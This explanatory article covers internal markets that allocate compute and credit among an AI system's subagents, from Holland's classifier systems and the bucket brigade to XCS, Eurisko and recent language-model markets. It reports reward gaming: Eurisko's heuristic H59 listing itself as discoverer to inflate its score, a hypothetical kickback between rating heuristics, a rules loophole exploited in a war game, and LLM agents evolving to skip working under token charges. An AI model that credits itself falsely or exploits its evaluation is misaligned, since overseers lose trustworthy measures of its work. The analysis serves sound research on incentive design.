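# Agoric computing and internal markets that allocate resources among the subagents of an AI system

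## What an internal market is and how profit can part from usefulness

In an internal market, the parts of an artificial intelligence (AI) system trade with one another. They bid for processor time or for the right to act next, pay each other for services, and remain in the system only as long as they can cover their costs. Each part, called a subagent, is a rule, a program or a language model with its own instructions. It acts on its own inputs and holds its own budget or score. The money is normally a number in a ledger, though some proposals would connect it to real currency.

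Interest in the idea has risen and fallen for about fifty years. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) trace it from John Holland's classifier systems, where simple if-then rules bid to post messages on a shared board, to Eric Baum's Hayek machine, where subagents buy and sell the right to act and collect reward. In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed running whole computers and networks as markets. They called such designs agoric systems, after *agora*, the Greek word for marketplace. In 2026 researchers built internal markets out of large language models.

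A market of this kind can allocate processor time and memory among the parts of a system. It can also assign credit, which means determining which parts contributed to a shared result and how much.

### Sharing out compute

Adding parts to a system quickly increases the compute it uses. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents searching for solutions to a problem in condensed-matter physics. With 5 agents, a group used between 173 and 271 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. With 18 agents the total was at least 423 million, and with 48 it was more than 930 million. The larger groups finished sooner and with better final results, but when they had used only as many tokens as two agents working alone, their results were worse than those of the two agents. Some person or rule has to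 determine how many agents run and what they work on.

The usual answer is a central scheduler, a program that applies one fixed rule to all the others. In a first-come, first-served queue, every program eventually gets its turn, but an urgent task waits behind any trivial one that arrived earlier. A round-robin scheduler gives all running processes equal turns, so a program can increase its share by copying itself. Suppose ten programs share a processor and one of them launches ten more copies of itself. That program now has eleven of the twenty processes, so its share rises from 10% to 55% while every other program's share halves. *Markets and Computation*, one of the 1988 agoric papers, describes the processor under such a rule as a commons and predicts a tragedy of the commons, in which programs overuse it. So resource capture, meaning that a program gains compute without raising the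 whole system's return, can happen without a market.

A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), describes the market alternative, in which the processor has an owner who auctions each slice of time to the highest bidder. The price rises when many programs compete, which gives less urgent ones a reason to wait. The owner doesn't need to know what any program is for, because the bids carry that information, much as Friedrich Hayek argued that prices do in human economies.

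Whether this beats a scheduler depends largely on scale. Bidding and bookkeeping also use compute, and *Markets and Computation* concedes that for small programs and small transactions they would outweigh any gain. It predicts "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) argue more strongly against central direction. They say that an orchestrator, a single program that creates the other agents and assigns their work, forces all information through one point and must track an ever longer list of agents. That may be right for language-model systems, but it does not follow from size alone. As *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out, large retailers and technology firms now solve planning problems with millions of variables, and their internal planning shows little sign of giving way to internal markets.

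### Deciding who earned the result

Assigning credit to individual decisions is a separate difficulty. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with a business owner whose only feedback is whether the firm goes bankrupt. The owner has made millions or billions of decisions about premises, staff and advertising, and a single yes or no doesn't show which of them helped or hurt. The mistake might have been the choice of accountant or the choice of city. An AI system that takes a hundred steps and then learns that its answer was wrong has the same problem.

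A central evaluator could try to judge every step, but to do so properly it would have to know how things would have gone had that step been different. Payments offer a way round this. In the design that Qi and colleagues use, the subagent that wins the right to act pays its bid to the subagent that acted just before it, and keeps any reward that its own action brings in. (The first winner has no predecessor and pays the house.)

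Suppose a searcher finds a document, a reader extracts a figure from it, and a writer turns the figure into an answer for which the user pays 10. The searcher pays the house 1 to begin, the reader pays the searcher 5 to take over, and the writer pays the reader 8. The searcher ends up 4 ahead, the reader 3 and the writer 2. Nobody inspects the searcher's work. The searcher earns money because the reader bids for the partly finished task, and a reader that habitually overpaid for bad documents would run out of funds.

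A designer can use a market to allocate resources without also using it to assign credit. An operating system that auctions processor time may have no final result to assign credit for. When Qi and colleagues test a trained population on new tasks, they still use the auction to choose which agent acts, but they switch off all payments, rewards and rent.

### Budgets, rent, bankruptcy and copying

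Every design uses bids and budgets. A bid is the amount a subagent offers for a resource or for the right to act. Its budget, or wealth, is the balance it has left from past dealings. Many designs tie the two together. In the basic algorithm of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a subagent bids the sum it would like to offer or the sum it owns, whichever is smaller. Its past income therefore limits its influence. For example, a subagent that values a slot at 10 but holds only 5 loses to one that values the slot at 7 and holds at least that much.

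Rent is a regular charge for existing or for using memory and processor time. Qi and colleagues take the same amount from every agent between tasks. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest taking a small fraction of the current owner's wealth at each step, so that no owner can profit by holding out. In Drexler and Miller's storage scheme, landlords own the memory and set rents by auction, and an object that cannot pay loses its space. Rent removes subagents that do nothing, but it also puts specialists at a disadvantage. If rent is 1 per task, a subagent that acts on one task in fifty must net 50 on that task to cover its rent, however much the system needs it then.

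A subagent goes bankrupt when the system removes it for lack of funds, which in *Economy of Minds* means a balance below zero. The system replaces removed subagents through reproduction by wealth, copying rich subagents with small changes and giving each copy a starting balance. If the subagents are language models that differ only in their written instructions, it makes these changes by rewording the instructions. Qi and colleagues also create some newcomers by amending the instructions of bankrupt agents, which keeps the population from settling too early on one way of working.

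### First-price and second-price auctions

Suppose one slice of processor time is for sale, and three subagents, A, B and C, value it at 10, 7 and 4, the extra income it would bring each of them. Each submits one bid without seeing the others' bids.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If all three bid their true values, A wins and pays 10 for something worth 10 to it, so A gains nothing and the seller gets the whole gain. A would do better to bid 7.10 and keep 2.90, but that works only if A can predict that B will bid 7, and B has the same reason to bid low. If B bids 6 and A bids 5.50 because it expects B to bid even lower, B wins, and the slice produces 7 instead of the 10 it could have produced for A.

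Auction theory gives the best amount to shade a bid under strict conditions. If every bidder knows how many rivals it has and that all values are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution starting at zero, then three bidders should each offer two-thirds of their value. A, B and C would offer about 6.67, 4.67 and 2.67, and A would win after all. A population of subagents that keeps losing and gaining members will seldom meet those conditions.

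William Vickrey proposed a different rule in 1961, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. The highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Now A can bid 10, win, pay 7 and keep 3. Bidding 8 or 15 would change nothing, because B's bid sets the price. If A bid 6, it would lose the slice and the gain of 3. B bids 7, loses and pays nothing. To win, B would have to bid more than 10 and pay 10 for something worth 7 to it, a loss of 3. C would lose 6 if it outbid A.

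The textbook chapter *Auction Games* sets out the general argument case by case. Let *v* be a bidder's value and *h* the highest bid among its rivals. Winning yields *v* − *h* regardless of the bidder's own bid, so the bidder should win exactly when *v* is greater than *h*. Bidding *v* achieves that. Bidding less changes the result only when *h* falls between the bid and *v*, and the bidder then misses a profit. Bidding more changes the result only when *h* falls between *v* and the bid, and the bidder then wins at a loss. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* explains to general readers that the rule removes the guessing game and rewards honesty.

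Drexler and Miller chose a variant of the second-price auction for processor time because they reasoned that a computer system benefits when bidders estimate what a slice of time is worth, but not when they guess a rival's bid.

The guarantee covers only a single sale among bidders that do not collude and can afford what they bid. More important for an AI system, it concerns what the slice is worth to the bidder. If A values the slice at 10 only because a flaw in the payment rule credits A with another subagent's work, a second-price auction will give A the slice just as reliably.

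### Profit and contribution

A subagent's contribution is the difference its presence makes to the return of the whole system. Its profit is what it takes in less what it pays out. A market does not by definition make these equal. When earnings decide which subagents survive and which ones the system copies, the system selects for earnings, which match contribution only if the rules make them match. The central question about internal markets is therefore which rules let a subagent profit only by serving the whole system, and which let it profit by capturing money, credit or compute instead.

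Whether profit matches usefulness depends partly on what funders pay for. Miller and Drexler (1988) observe in *Comparative Ecology* that if outsiders control the supply of funds, programs will evolve to meet the outsiders' criteria for handing out funds, so those criteria are in effect the problem the system is solving. For example, if funders pay for answers that look convincing rather than for correct proofs, the programs will evolve to produce answers that look convincing, whether or not they are correct.

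An object can also be useful without being paid for it. In the storage scheme, an object that several others rely on charges them all a fee to cover its rent, and Drexler and Miller ask why any one client should pay if the rest will. If no client pays, the object runs out of money even though they all need it.

None of this requires a subagent that wants or understands money. The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made the same argument about human firms. He imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Before long, only the travelers on that road are still moving. An observer might call them wise, though none of them knew which road had gasoline. Profitable firms survive in the same way, whatever their owners intended or understood. Miller and Drexler extend the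 point to politicians who win votes and agencies that win budgets, and attribute the outcome to "evolutionary forces-not psychology".

Alchian's argument also gives a reason not to read too much into wealth. Survivors need only do better than their actual competitors, and some do so by luck. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians are paired off to toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level again with the other. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, with the first winner still ahead by chance alone. In a large population of subagents, a rich one may likewise be lucky rather than useful.

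Selection of this sort should nevertheless be stronger in software than among firms. Programs can be copied exactly, but a successful company cannot clone itself, which *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives as the reason firms today are not all descended from one superbly efficient ancestor. Miller and Drexler add that money earned by a good business idea goes to the person who holds it, while a program in a computational market can spend its earnings directly on more processing power and on copies of itself. They counted this as an advantage, which it is as long as a program's earnings reflect its usefulness.

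*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows this process in agents that, by design, could not intend it. In each of 25 rounds, populations of twenty language-model agents received a new arithmetic problem that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their written instructions. They had no memory, received no feedback, and did not know that a payment rule existed. Each started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a copy of one of the five most profitable agents, with reworded instructions, replaced it.

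In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right four times in five to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market errors were free, but each token of output cost 1 unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer whether the answer was right or wrong. Token use fell by about half, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the surviving agents were those whose instructions led them to skip the written working. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations with no money, removing two agents at random each round, to see what the rewording did by itself. Accuracy in those populations rose from 38% to 67%, a change that was not statistically significant but was in the opposite direction from the fall in the market that charged for tokens.

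## Holland's bucket brigade and the free riders in classifier systems, 1976 to 1995

Holland's classifier systems were the first of these markets, and they had most of the problems that later designers tried to solve. Holland set out the idea in 1976 and built a working version with Judith Reitman in 1978. His 1980s design, which Bull and Kovacs describe in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, became the standard. David Goldberg used it in 1983 to control a simulated gas pipeline, an early application that Bull recounts in *Learning Classifier Systems*. Goldberg's system had only 60 rules. It had to detect leaks and set the inflow using hourly readings of pressure and flow, and it became an effective controller after about 1,000 simulated days.

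### Rules that bid and reproduce

Each rule, or classifier, has a condition and an action, both written as strings of the characters 0, 1 and #. In a condition, # matches either digit, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. In an action, # copies the digit from the same position in the incoming message. The rule "if 1#1, then 0#0" turns the message 101 into 000. The system starts with random rules.

The rules communicate through a message list, which all of them can read. At each step the system posts a coded description of its surroundings there and compares every rule's condition with the messages on the list. The rules that match then bid for the right to act, according to a fixed formula:

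bid = *b* × specificity × strength

Here *b* is a constant well below 1, specificity is the share of the condition's characters that are not wildcards, and strength is the rule's current balance. With *b* at 0.1 and a strength of 300, a rule with the condition 111 bids 30, and one with the condition 1#1 bids 20. The system draws the winner at random, with odds proportional to the bids, so the first rule would beat the second three times in five. Because the formula sets every bid, a rule cannot shade its bid the way a bidder in a first-price auction would.

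The winner's action goes to the environment and onto the message list. Further winners can post messages in the remaining places. All the winners pay their bids into a "bucket", and the winners of the previous step split its contents equally, since their actions and messages made the current ones possible. Any outside reward goes to the rule whose action produced it. Holland compared each rule to a middleman in a commercial chain, who buys from one neighbor and sells to the next. He called the scheme the bucket brigade, and the agents in *Economy of Minds* pay their predecessors in much the same way.

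Many versions also charge taxes, which are a form of rent. Stewart Wilson's ZCS, a simplified "zeroth-level" classifier system published in 1994, takes away at each step a small fraction of the strength of every rule that matched the situation but proposed an action other than the one chosen. The tax reduces the influence of rules that seldom win, but it can also weaken good ones. Cliff and Ross point out in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* (1995) that if the system happens to choose an inferior move several times in a row, the rules for the better move lose strength each time.

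Every so often a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection, replaces some of the rules, usually weak ones, with new ones. It picks two parent rules with probability proportional to their strength, so a rule of strength 500 is five times as likely to be picked as one of strength 100. It copies the parents, occasionally changes a character at random, and may swap the ends of the two copies. For example, swapping the ends of 000:000 and 111:111 after the second character yields 001:111 and 110:000. Strength therefore determines both how often a rule acts and how often the system copies it.

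### How reward moves back along a chain

Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, analyzed a simplified system in which one rule acts at a time and specificity plays no part. Each time a rule acts, its strength *S* changes as follows:

new *S* = *S* − *bS* + *P*

The rule pays its bid, *bS*, and receives a payment, *P*, which is the next rule's bid if another rule acts next, or the outside reward if the action brings one.

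Suppose three rules always act in the same order, the third one's action brings a reward of 50, *b* is 0.1, and all three start with a strength of 100. On the first trial each rule bids 10. The first rule pays its bid to the system, the second pays the first, and the third pays the second. The first two rules stay at 100, while the third receives the reward and rises to 140. On the next trial the third rule bids 14, so the second gains 4. The first rule gains nothing until the third trial, when the second bids 10.4.

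| Trials completed | First rule | Second rule | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 10 | 128 | 206 | 361 |
| 20 | 229 | 343 | 451 |
| 50 | 455 | 486 | 498 |
| 100 | 499 | 500 | 500 |

All three strengths settle at 500, because each rule then pays a tenth of its strength, 50, which is exactly what it receives. Grefenstette proved that in a chain of any length, all the rules have the same strength once payments balance. At that point no rule makes a profit, and each rule's strength reflects the price its output fetches.

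Suppose a fourth rule joins the middle of the chain and only uses up a step. It buys for 50 and sells for 50, so it too settles at 500, and the genetic algorithm will copy it as often as the useful rules. ZCS discourages these idle rules by reducing each payment by a fixed percentage as it passes backward, so short routes to a reward pay more than long ones. But the discount causes problems when even the shortest route is long.

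### Free riders

The three-rule chain had only one active rule per step, but Holland's full system allows several. Suppose two rules are active when the reward of 50 arrives, and they share it equally. One chose the move that earned the reward, and the other posted a message that no rule used. Each receives 25 and settles at a strength of 250, where a tenth of its strength equals its income. If the idle rule received only what its own message earned, it would lose a tenth of its strength every time it won a bid and end up near zero. Because the reward is shared, it ends up as strong as the useful rule, and their strengths don't show which one helped.

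The idle rule also weakens the useful rule, which settles at a strength of 250 instead of the 500 it would have reached on its own. Suppose a rival rule proposes a worse move that brings a reward of 30, which gives it a strength of 300. The useful rule would have beaten this rival about 62% of the time at a strength of 500, but at 250 it wins only 45% of the time, so the system makes the worse move more often than the better one. The problem can grow because the idle rule is strong enough to reproduce. With four copies of it present, all five rules receive 10 each and settle at 100.

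Designs differ in what the active rules share. In the version that Bull and Kovacs describe, a single rule receives the outside reward, but all the winners of the previous step share the bucket, so a rule that contributed nothing can still collect part of it. ZCS also splits the outside reward, but only among the rules that proposed the chosen action. It chooses an action after adding up the strengths of the rules behind each one, so two rules at 250 carry as much weight as one at 500. This keeps redundancy from distorting the choice, but a redundant rule in such a pair still receives half the income and produces half the offspring. Eric Baum later attributed the weakness of classifier systems to a lack of property rights.

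Sharing supports free riders, but abolishing it would create a different problem because it also keeps specialists in the population. Bull and Kovacs report a mathematical model by Robert Smith and Manuel Valenzuela-Rendón (1989), who followed a population of 18 possible rules on three small logic tasks. Without sharing, the genetic algorithm filled the population with whichever rules earned most and lost others that the task also needed. When similar rules had to share their reward, complete sets of rules survived in two of the three tasks. Sharing helps because the tenth copy of a high-earning rule then earns less than the first copy of a rule for a neglected situation.

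### A losing move that earns a good price

Grefenstette showed that the bucket brigade can reward a harmful rule even when only one rule acts at a time. His example resembles the end of a game of Othello. Each game starts from one of two positions, chosen at random, and lasts three moves. From the first position, play always leads to a finishing move that wins by a wide margin, for a reward of 1,000. From the second position, the system has to choose between two rules. One is safe and leads to a narrow win worth 300. The other leads to a position that the finishing rule also matches, but there the finishing move loses the game and earns nothing. (The system pays out a tenth of each reward, so a rule that always earns 1,000 settles at a strength of 1,000.)

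After 1,000 games with the genetic algorithm switched off, the safe rule had a strength of 300 and the losing rule had 644. The finishing rule pays a tenth of its strength to whichever rule acted before it, whether the position is winning or hopeless. Its wins from the first starting position therefore cover its payments to the losing rule for hopeless positions.

The losses lower the finishing rule's strength, but not enough. In the steady state, where each rule's payments equal its income, the finishing rule and the losing rule both have a strength of 600. The system then picks the losing rule two times out of three and earns an average of 550 per game. Grefenstette measured 526, out of a possible 650.

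Thomas Westerdale had offered an explanation in 1985, which Grefenstette reports and supports. A rule's condition describes a set of situations, and the bucket brigade treats each of those situations as a subgoal and rewards rules that reach it. The losing rule is rewarded because it reaches a subgoal of the finishing rule, whether or not the finishing rule can do anything useful from there. Westerdale still thought the method could be repaired, and published *A Defense of the Bucket Brigade* in 1989.

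For comparison, Grefenstette tested a "profit-sharing plan" in which rules do not pay each other. The system waits until the game ends, collects a bid from every rule that acted, and pays each the same fraction of the final reward. The losing rule's strength fell to 4, and the average reward rose to 628. Grefenstette built this game to expose the flaw, but he expected the same situation to be common in any large problem where rules match more than one state. In a harder test with 288 states and eight moves per task, the profit-sharing plan averaged 632 out of a possible 1,000, the bucket brigade 468, and random moves 250. He warned that the figures depended on many settings that nobody yet knew how to tune.

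The profit-sharing plan is closer to central bookkeeping than to a market. It has to record which rules acted, and someone has to define where an episode begins and ends. If an episode ends too early, a rule that prepared a later success gets no credit for it. The plan also assumes a single chain of active rules, so it may not suit a system in which many rules act in parallel. The bucket brigade doesn't need the record, the episode boundaries or the single chain, because each payment involves only rules that acted one after the other.

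### Rules that match too much

The finishing rule in the Othello example is over-general, meaning it matches situations that call for different actions. Such a rule can spend what it earns in one situation to win the right to act in another.

Suppose that in situation X a narrow rule always proposes the best move, which earns 300. A broader rule matches both X and Y and always proposes a different move, which earns 0 in X and 1,000 in Y. If the broader rule acts equally often in both, its strength settles around 500, so it outbids the narrow rule in X even though its move there earns nothing. Bull confirmed with a model published in 2002 that when rules do not share reward, a rule with a higher average payoff can drive a correct one to extinction.

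Holland meant general rules to supply default actions and more specific rules to override them in exceptional cases, which is why specificity appears in the bidding formula. A new specific rule outbids a general rule of equal strength, but their strengths don't stay equal. If every action earns 50, each rule gains strength until it bids 50. With *b* at 0.1, a rule with the condition 111 bids 50 at a strength of 500, while a rule with the condition 1## needs a strength of 1,500. The two rules then bid the same amount, and the general rule is three times as likely to reproduce. Bull and Kovacs note that these hierarchies of defaults and exceptions were difficult to form and maintain, and that researchers had largely lost interest in them by the early 1990s.

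Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, explains the difficulty in economic terms. The rules are indifferent to risk, because a rule's bid settles at its average return, however much that return varies. A rule that earns 50 every time bids about the same as one that alternates between 100 and nothing. The market therefore does not penalize an over-general rule for the wide swings in income that show it is acting in the wrong places.

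### Long chains

The bucket brigade also moves reward backward slowly. In the three-rule chain, the last rule reaches a strength of 450 after 20 trials, but the first takes 49. In a chain of ten rules, the first takes 135 trials, even if the chain runs perfectly each time. Until then, an early rule is weak, so it may be outbid by a competing rule or replaced by a new one.

Wilson and Goldberg argued in their critical review of classifier systems (1989), which Cliff and Ross quote, that early rules in a sequence tend to stay weaker than later ones however often the sequence runs. The system may leave the sequence at any step, so an early rule is less likely to lead to a reward than a late one. Late rules also tend to belong to several sequences, so they collect reward more often.

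Cliff and Ross were surprised that ZCS had trouble with such short chains. They used it to guide a simulated animal along a single winding path through trees to food at one end. The animal started each trial at a random point on the path and could see the eight cells around it. Only one of the eight moves from any cell brought it closer to the food. ZCS learned a six-cell path well, relapsed occasionally on paths of nine or ten cells, and at its worst did worse than random wandering on paths of twelve or more. One run on a thirteen-cell path found a nearly perfect set of rules, then did worse than chance for about 500 trials.

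They traced the collapses to two causes. The first was that reproduction favored rules for cells near the food. On a fourteen-cell path, even a perfect animal passes through the cell next to the food fourteen times as often as through the farthest one. ZCS also discounted each backward payment by 29%, so rules for the nearest cell received about 85 times as much reward per visit as rules for the farthest. Rules for near cells multiplied, and because the population was fixed at 400, their offspring displaced the weak rules for distant cells. The system then had to learn those cells again. None of the rules was faulty, but selection by income gave too little weight to necessary work far from the reward.

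The second and more important cause was over-general rules. The second and seventh cells from the food differ in only two of their eight neighbors, but the animal has to go south from one and north from the other. A rule with wildcards for those two neighbors matches both cells. It gains strength near the food, and that strength then leads it to send the animal the wrong way farther out. To isolate the effect, Cliff and Ross trained ZCS on a path of four cells and then examined what it would do on a path of eighteen. The rules strongly favored wrong moves in eight of the fourteen cells that the system had never encountered.

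Researchers tried several repairs. Wilson's *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* (1987) proposed organizing behavior in levels and passing payments only within a level. In Grefenstette's illustration, entering a restaurant, getting a table and eating would form one short chain, while finding the door and opening it would form another. Liepins's *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment* (1989) combined the bucket brigade with two other methods and got better results on simple mazes. One of those methods averages reward backward over the rules that acted. Rick Riolo added "bridge" rules to help credit cross long sequences.

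Grefenstette's own solution, a system called RUDI, selects whole lists of rules for reproduction instead of using the market to select individual rules. It keeps 50 complete lists and copies them according to the average reward each earns. Individual strengths still affect which rule acts, and bucket-brigade strengths help keep rules that work in sequence together when lists exchange parts. On the 288-state task, RUDI averaged 943 out of 1,000, while a version without that grouping averaged 791. An idle rule in such a list cannot multiply by taking income from its partners, although it can survive if the rest of the list does well.

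### Wilson's answer

In 1995 Wilson published XCS, which still evolves individual rules but no longer copies the ones that earn most. It copies those whose predictions of payoff are most accurate. Each rule keeps a prediction, *p*, of the payoff that follows its action, an estimate, *ε*, of its usual error, and a separate fitness, *F*, which governs reproduction. After each action the system takes the rules that proposed it, known as the action set, and compares their predictions with the actual payoff, *P*. It then updates each rule in five steps, with *β* as a learning rate between 0 and 1:

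1. The error moves toward the size of the latest miss: *ε* becomes *ε* + *β*(|*P* − *p*| − *ε*).
2. The prediction moves toward the payoff: *p* becomes *p* + *β*(*P* − *p*).
3. Accuracy, *κ*, is 1 if the error is below a tolerance *ε*₀. Otherwise it is *α*(*ε*₀/*ε*)^*ν*, where *α* and *ν* are constants that determine how steeply accuracy falls as the error grows.
4. The system divides each rule's accuracy by the total accuracy of the action set to get its relative accuracy, *κ*′.
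5. Fitness moves toward relative accuracy: *F* becomes *F* + *β*(*κ*′ − *F*). (For a new rule, the system uses a plain average at first.)

If more steps follow, the payoff for an earlier action includes the discounted value of the action the system predicts will be best at the next step. Later rewards still affect the values of earlier actions, but the system passes them back by revising its predictions instead of having one rule pay another.

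The broad rule that earns 0 in situation X and 1,000 in Y settles on a prediction of around 500, so it is wrong by about 500 every time. With a tolerance of 10 and both constants set to 1, its accuracy is 10/500, or 0.02. A narrower rule that predicts 0 for the same move in X is always right, so its accuracy is 1. Within the action set, the narrow rule gets about 98% of the fitness and the broad one about 2%, although the broad rule earns far more.

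The system chooses its moves by averaging the rules' predictions for each one, weighted by fitness. In X, the expected payoff of the bad move is now about 10, so the system chooses the move that earns 300. The narrow rule is useful because it predicts a payoff of zero, but in Holland's market it would have run out of strength.

XCS removes one advantage of free riding by separating income from reproduction, so a rule that earns extra income from another rule's work gains no offspring from it. An idle rule also can't reduce its neighbors' payoff, because XCS compares every prediction in the action set with the same full amount. The rules do share fitness, however, so a redundant but accurate rule still takes a portion of it. XCS also penalizes an over-general rule for variation in its income, which Holland's market did not do.

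Pier Luca Lanzi describes a gap in this protection. Because fitness depends on relative accuracy, a rule with no rivals in its situation scores well however inaccurate it is. If the broad rule were alone in its action set, its relative accuracy would be 0.02 divided by 0.02, or 1, and it could reproduce freely until a more accurate competitor appeared.

XCS gives up most of the market, with no bids, no budgets that limit a rule's influence, and no payments between rules. Instead, the system scores every prediction against the outcome, much as a central evaluator would. It is also designed to build a complete map of the reward for each action in each situation, so it uses some of its limited population of rules to describe bad actions accurately. Holland's later systems and ZCS are designed only to find the best action. Wilson's change partly revived an older idea, because Holland and Reitman's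 1978 system had also judged rules largely by how well they predicted reward, before the bucket brigade replaced that method.

Bull and Kovacs credit XCS with reviving the field. It solved several well-known test problems optimally and did well in data mining. But they also report that ZCS, in which a rule's survival still depends on its earnings, later performed optimally on several standard problems. Larry Bull and Jacob Hurst obtained that result in 2002 and found that sharing reward can limit over-general rules, but ZCS was particularly sensitive to some of its settings.

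## Eurisko's self-crediting rule and the agoric proposal, 1981 to 1988

A rule in Holland's system could gain strength only by winning bids and collecting payments. The rules in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University, could also alter the records that determined how highly the program valued them. One rule soon did this, and Mark Miller and Eric Drexler later used the incident to argue for software markets with enforced property rights.

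### A rule that listed itself as a discoverer

Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalize it". Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), explains that an earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics and had stalled, apparently because it could not find new ones. Eurisko could find new heuristics. It stored each one in the same kind of record as a mathematical function or a weapon in a war game, so heuristics could examine, change and delete one another.

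These records carried scores from 0 to 1,000, called Worth. The record for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, had two scores, both starting at 500. One rated the gun as a weapon and fell to 100 because ships in the simulated battles soon had enough armor to withstand energy guns. The other rated how useful the record itself had been to Eurisko. It fell to 400 after the program spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little.

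Worth helped direct the program's effort. Eurisko picked a topic, took the highest-rated task from that topic's list, and then ran the heuristics that seemed relevant. When several applied, it could favor those that were faster, more specific, or higher in Worth. The most general search methods rarely produced anything useful, so their Worth dropped. The program also learned from failed changes to its heuristics. It once replaced an "and" with an "or" in the conditions of heuristic H12. The new version seemed relevant much more often but was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it and created several heuristics that would have prevented the change.

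One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not at first see what made it so good. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code in a protected layer that the rest of the system could not modify. (Another faulty heuristic called for the removal of every heuristic that the machine had created. Eurisko happened to delete that one among the first, which solved the problem.)

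Lenat describes H59 in a single paragraph and does not report how much processor time it diverted. He also helped select heuristics during the war-game runs, checking the results about every twelve hours, deleting heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarding those he liked. The episode still shows that a program can produce a self-crediting rule that nobody wrote or intended. The high score did not itself reveal the trick, which Lenat found only because the score made him curious.

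### Why a conserved currency would help

Miller and Drexler call heuristics like H59 parasites because they consume resources and return nothing of value. They say this was possible because Eurisko's heuristics could assign value, and value was a claim on processor time. A heuristic could therefore create such claims out of nothing.

Banning heuristics from rewarding themselves would not be enough. Suppose one heuristic, the judge, always gives another a high rating. The second heuristic gains resources, and a variant of it that passes some of them back to the judge will do even better, because the judge's ratings count for more when it has more resources. Miller and Drexler compare this to a kickback, though it works even if the ratings themselves don't change.

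They also thought Lenat's repair limited Eurisko too much. A protected layer stops parasites only if it contains everything that assigns value, and then none of those parts can improve. AM had kept its judging rules fixed in much the same way, a restriction Eurisko was supposed to remove.

Miller and Drexler proposed to pay heuristics in a currency that no heuristic could create, and to charge them for processor time. Suppose two useless heuristics hold 100 units each. Every round, each pays the other 20 for a favorable rating and pays 5 for processor time. The payments between them cancel out, so each loses 5 units a round and is bankrupt after 20 rounds. A group of any size will also run out of money unless somebody outside it supplies more. Miller and Drexler liked this rule because it works without any knowledge of what the heuristics do.

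Conservation of money alone would not have stopped H59, however. Suppose a conjecture earns 90 units, which the system divides equally among the listed discoverers. Two real discoverers would get 45 each, but if H59 adds its name, all three get 30. The total is unchanged, yet H59 has taken a third of it, much as an idle rule in Holland's system could take a share of the bucket. Miller and Drexler's design therefore also needs property rights. In their market version of Eurisko, a heuristic's creators own shares in it under an agreement they make beforehand, and an outsider cannot add itself to the list.

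In that version, a heuristic charges its users the cost of running it plus a royalty for its creators. The creators may be other heuristics, which pay royalties to their own creators. People outside the system pay only for final results. Heuristics inside it can invest in work that they expect to pay off later, and those that invest badly lose money. The heuristics that judge unfinished work can therefore evolve, which Lenat's protected code could not. Miller and Drexler point out that Lenat was already acting as an outside funder when he decided which versions of Eurisko would get a computer.

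Even when outsiders make the payments, a program can exploit loopholes in their test, and Eurisko was very good at finding such loopholes. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a national tournament of the war game *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which players spent a trillion credits on a fleet. Most rivals brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko won with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons.

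Some of Eurisko's designs exploited quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 on board, which was still enough to run the ship. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a different fleet.

Lenat acknowledges that these discoveries had little to do with real naval warfare, but they served his purpose, which was to win the tournament. If a navy had used the same simulation to choose real ships, a market would have rewarded the crew trick just as much. Conserved money and secure ownership would have stopped H59, but preventing the crew trick would have required a better test.

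### What different rules select for

Miller and Drexler compare Eurisko with several other systems in which things compete, vary and multiply. For each, they ask which strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once most of the population follows it, no other strategy can spread.

They begin with Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which two programs repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In games of 200 moves among three kinds of program, "suckers" always cooperate, "con men" always defect, and "tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

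A con man earns 1,000 points from a sucker, while two suckers earn 600 each from one another, so con men multiply in a population of suckers. As the suckers disappear, con men increasingly meet each other and earn only 200. Two players of tit for tat earn 600 each, and tit for tat loses to a con man by only 199 to 204. With these payoffs, tit for tat does better than the con men once it makes up more than about one in 400 of the population. In a simulation Miller and Drexler ran, the con men came to dominate, eliminated the suckers and then died out.

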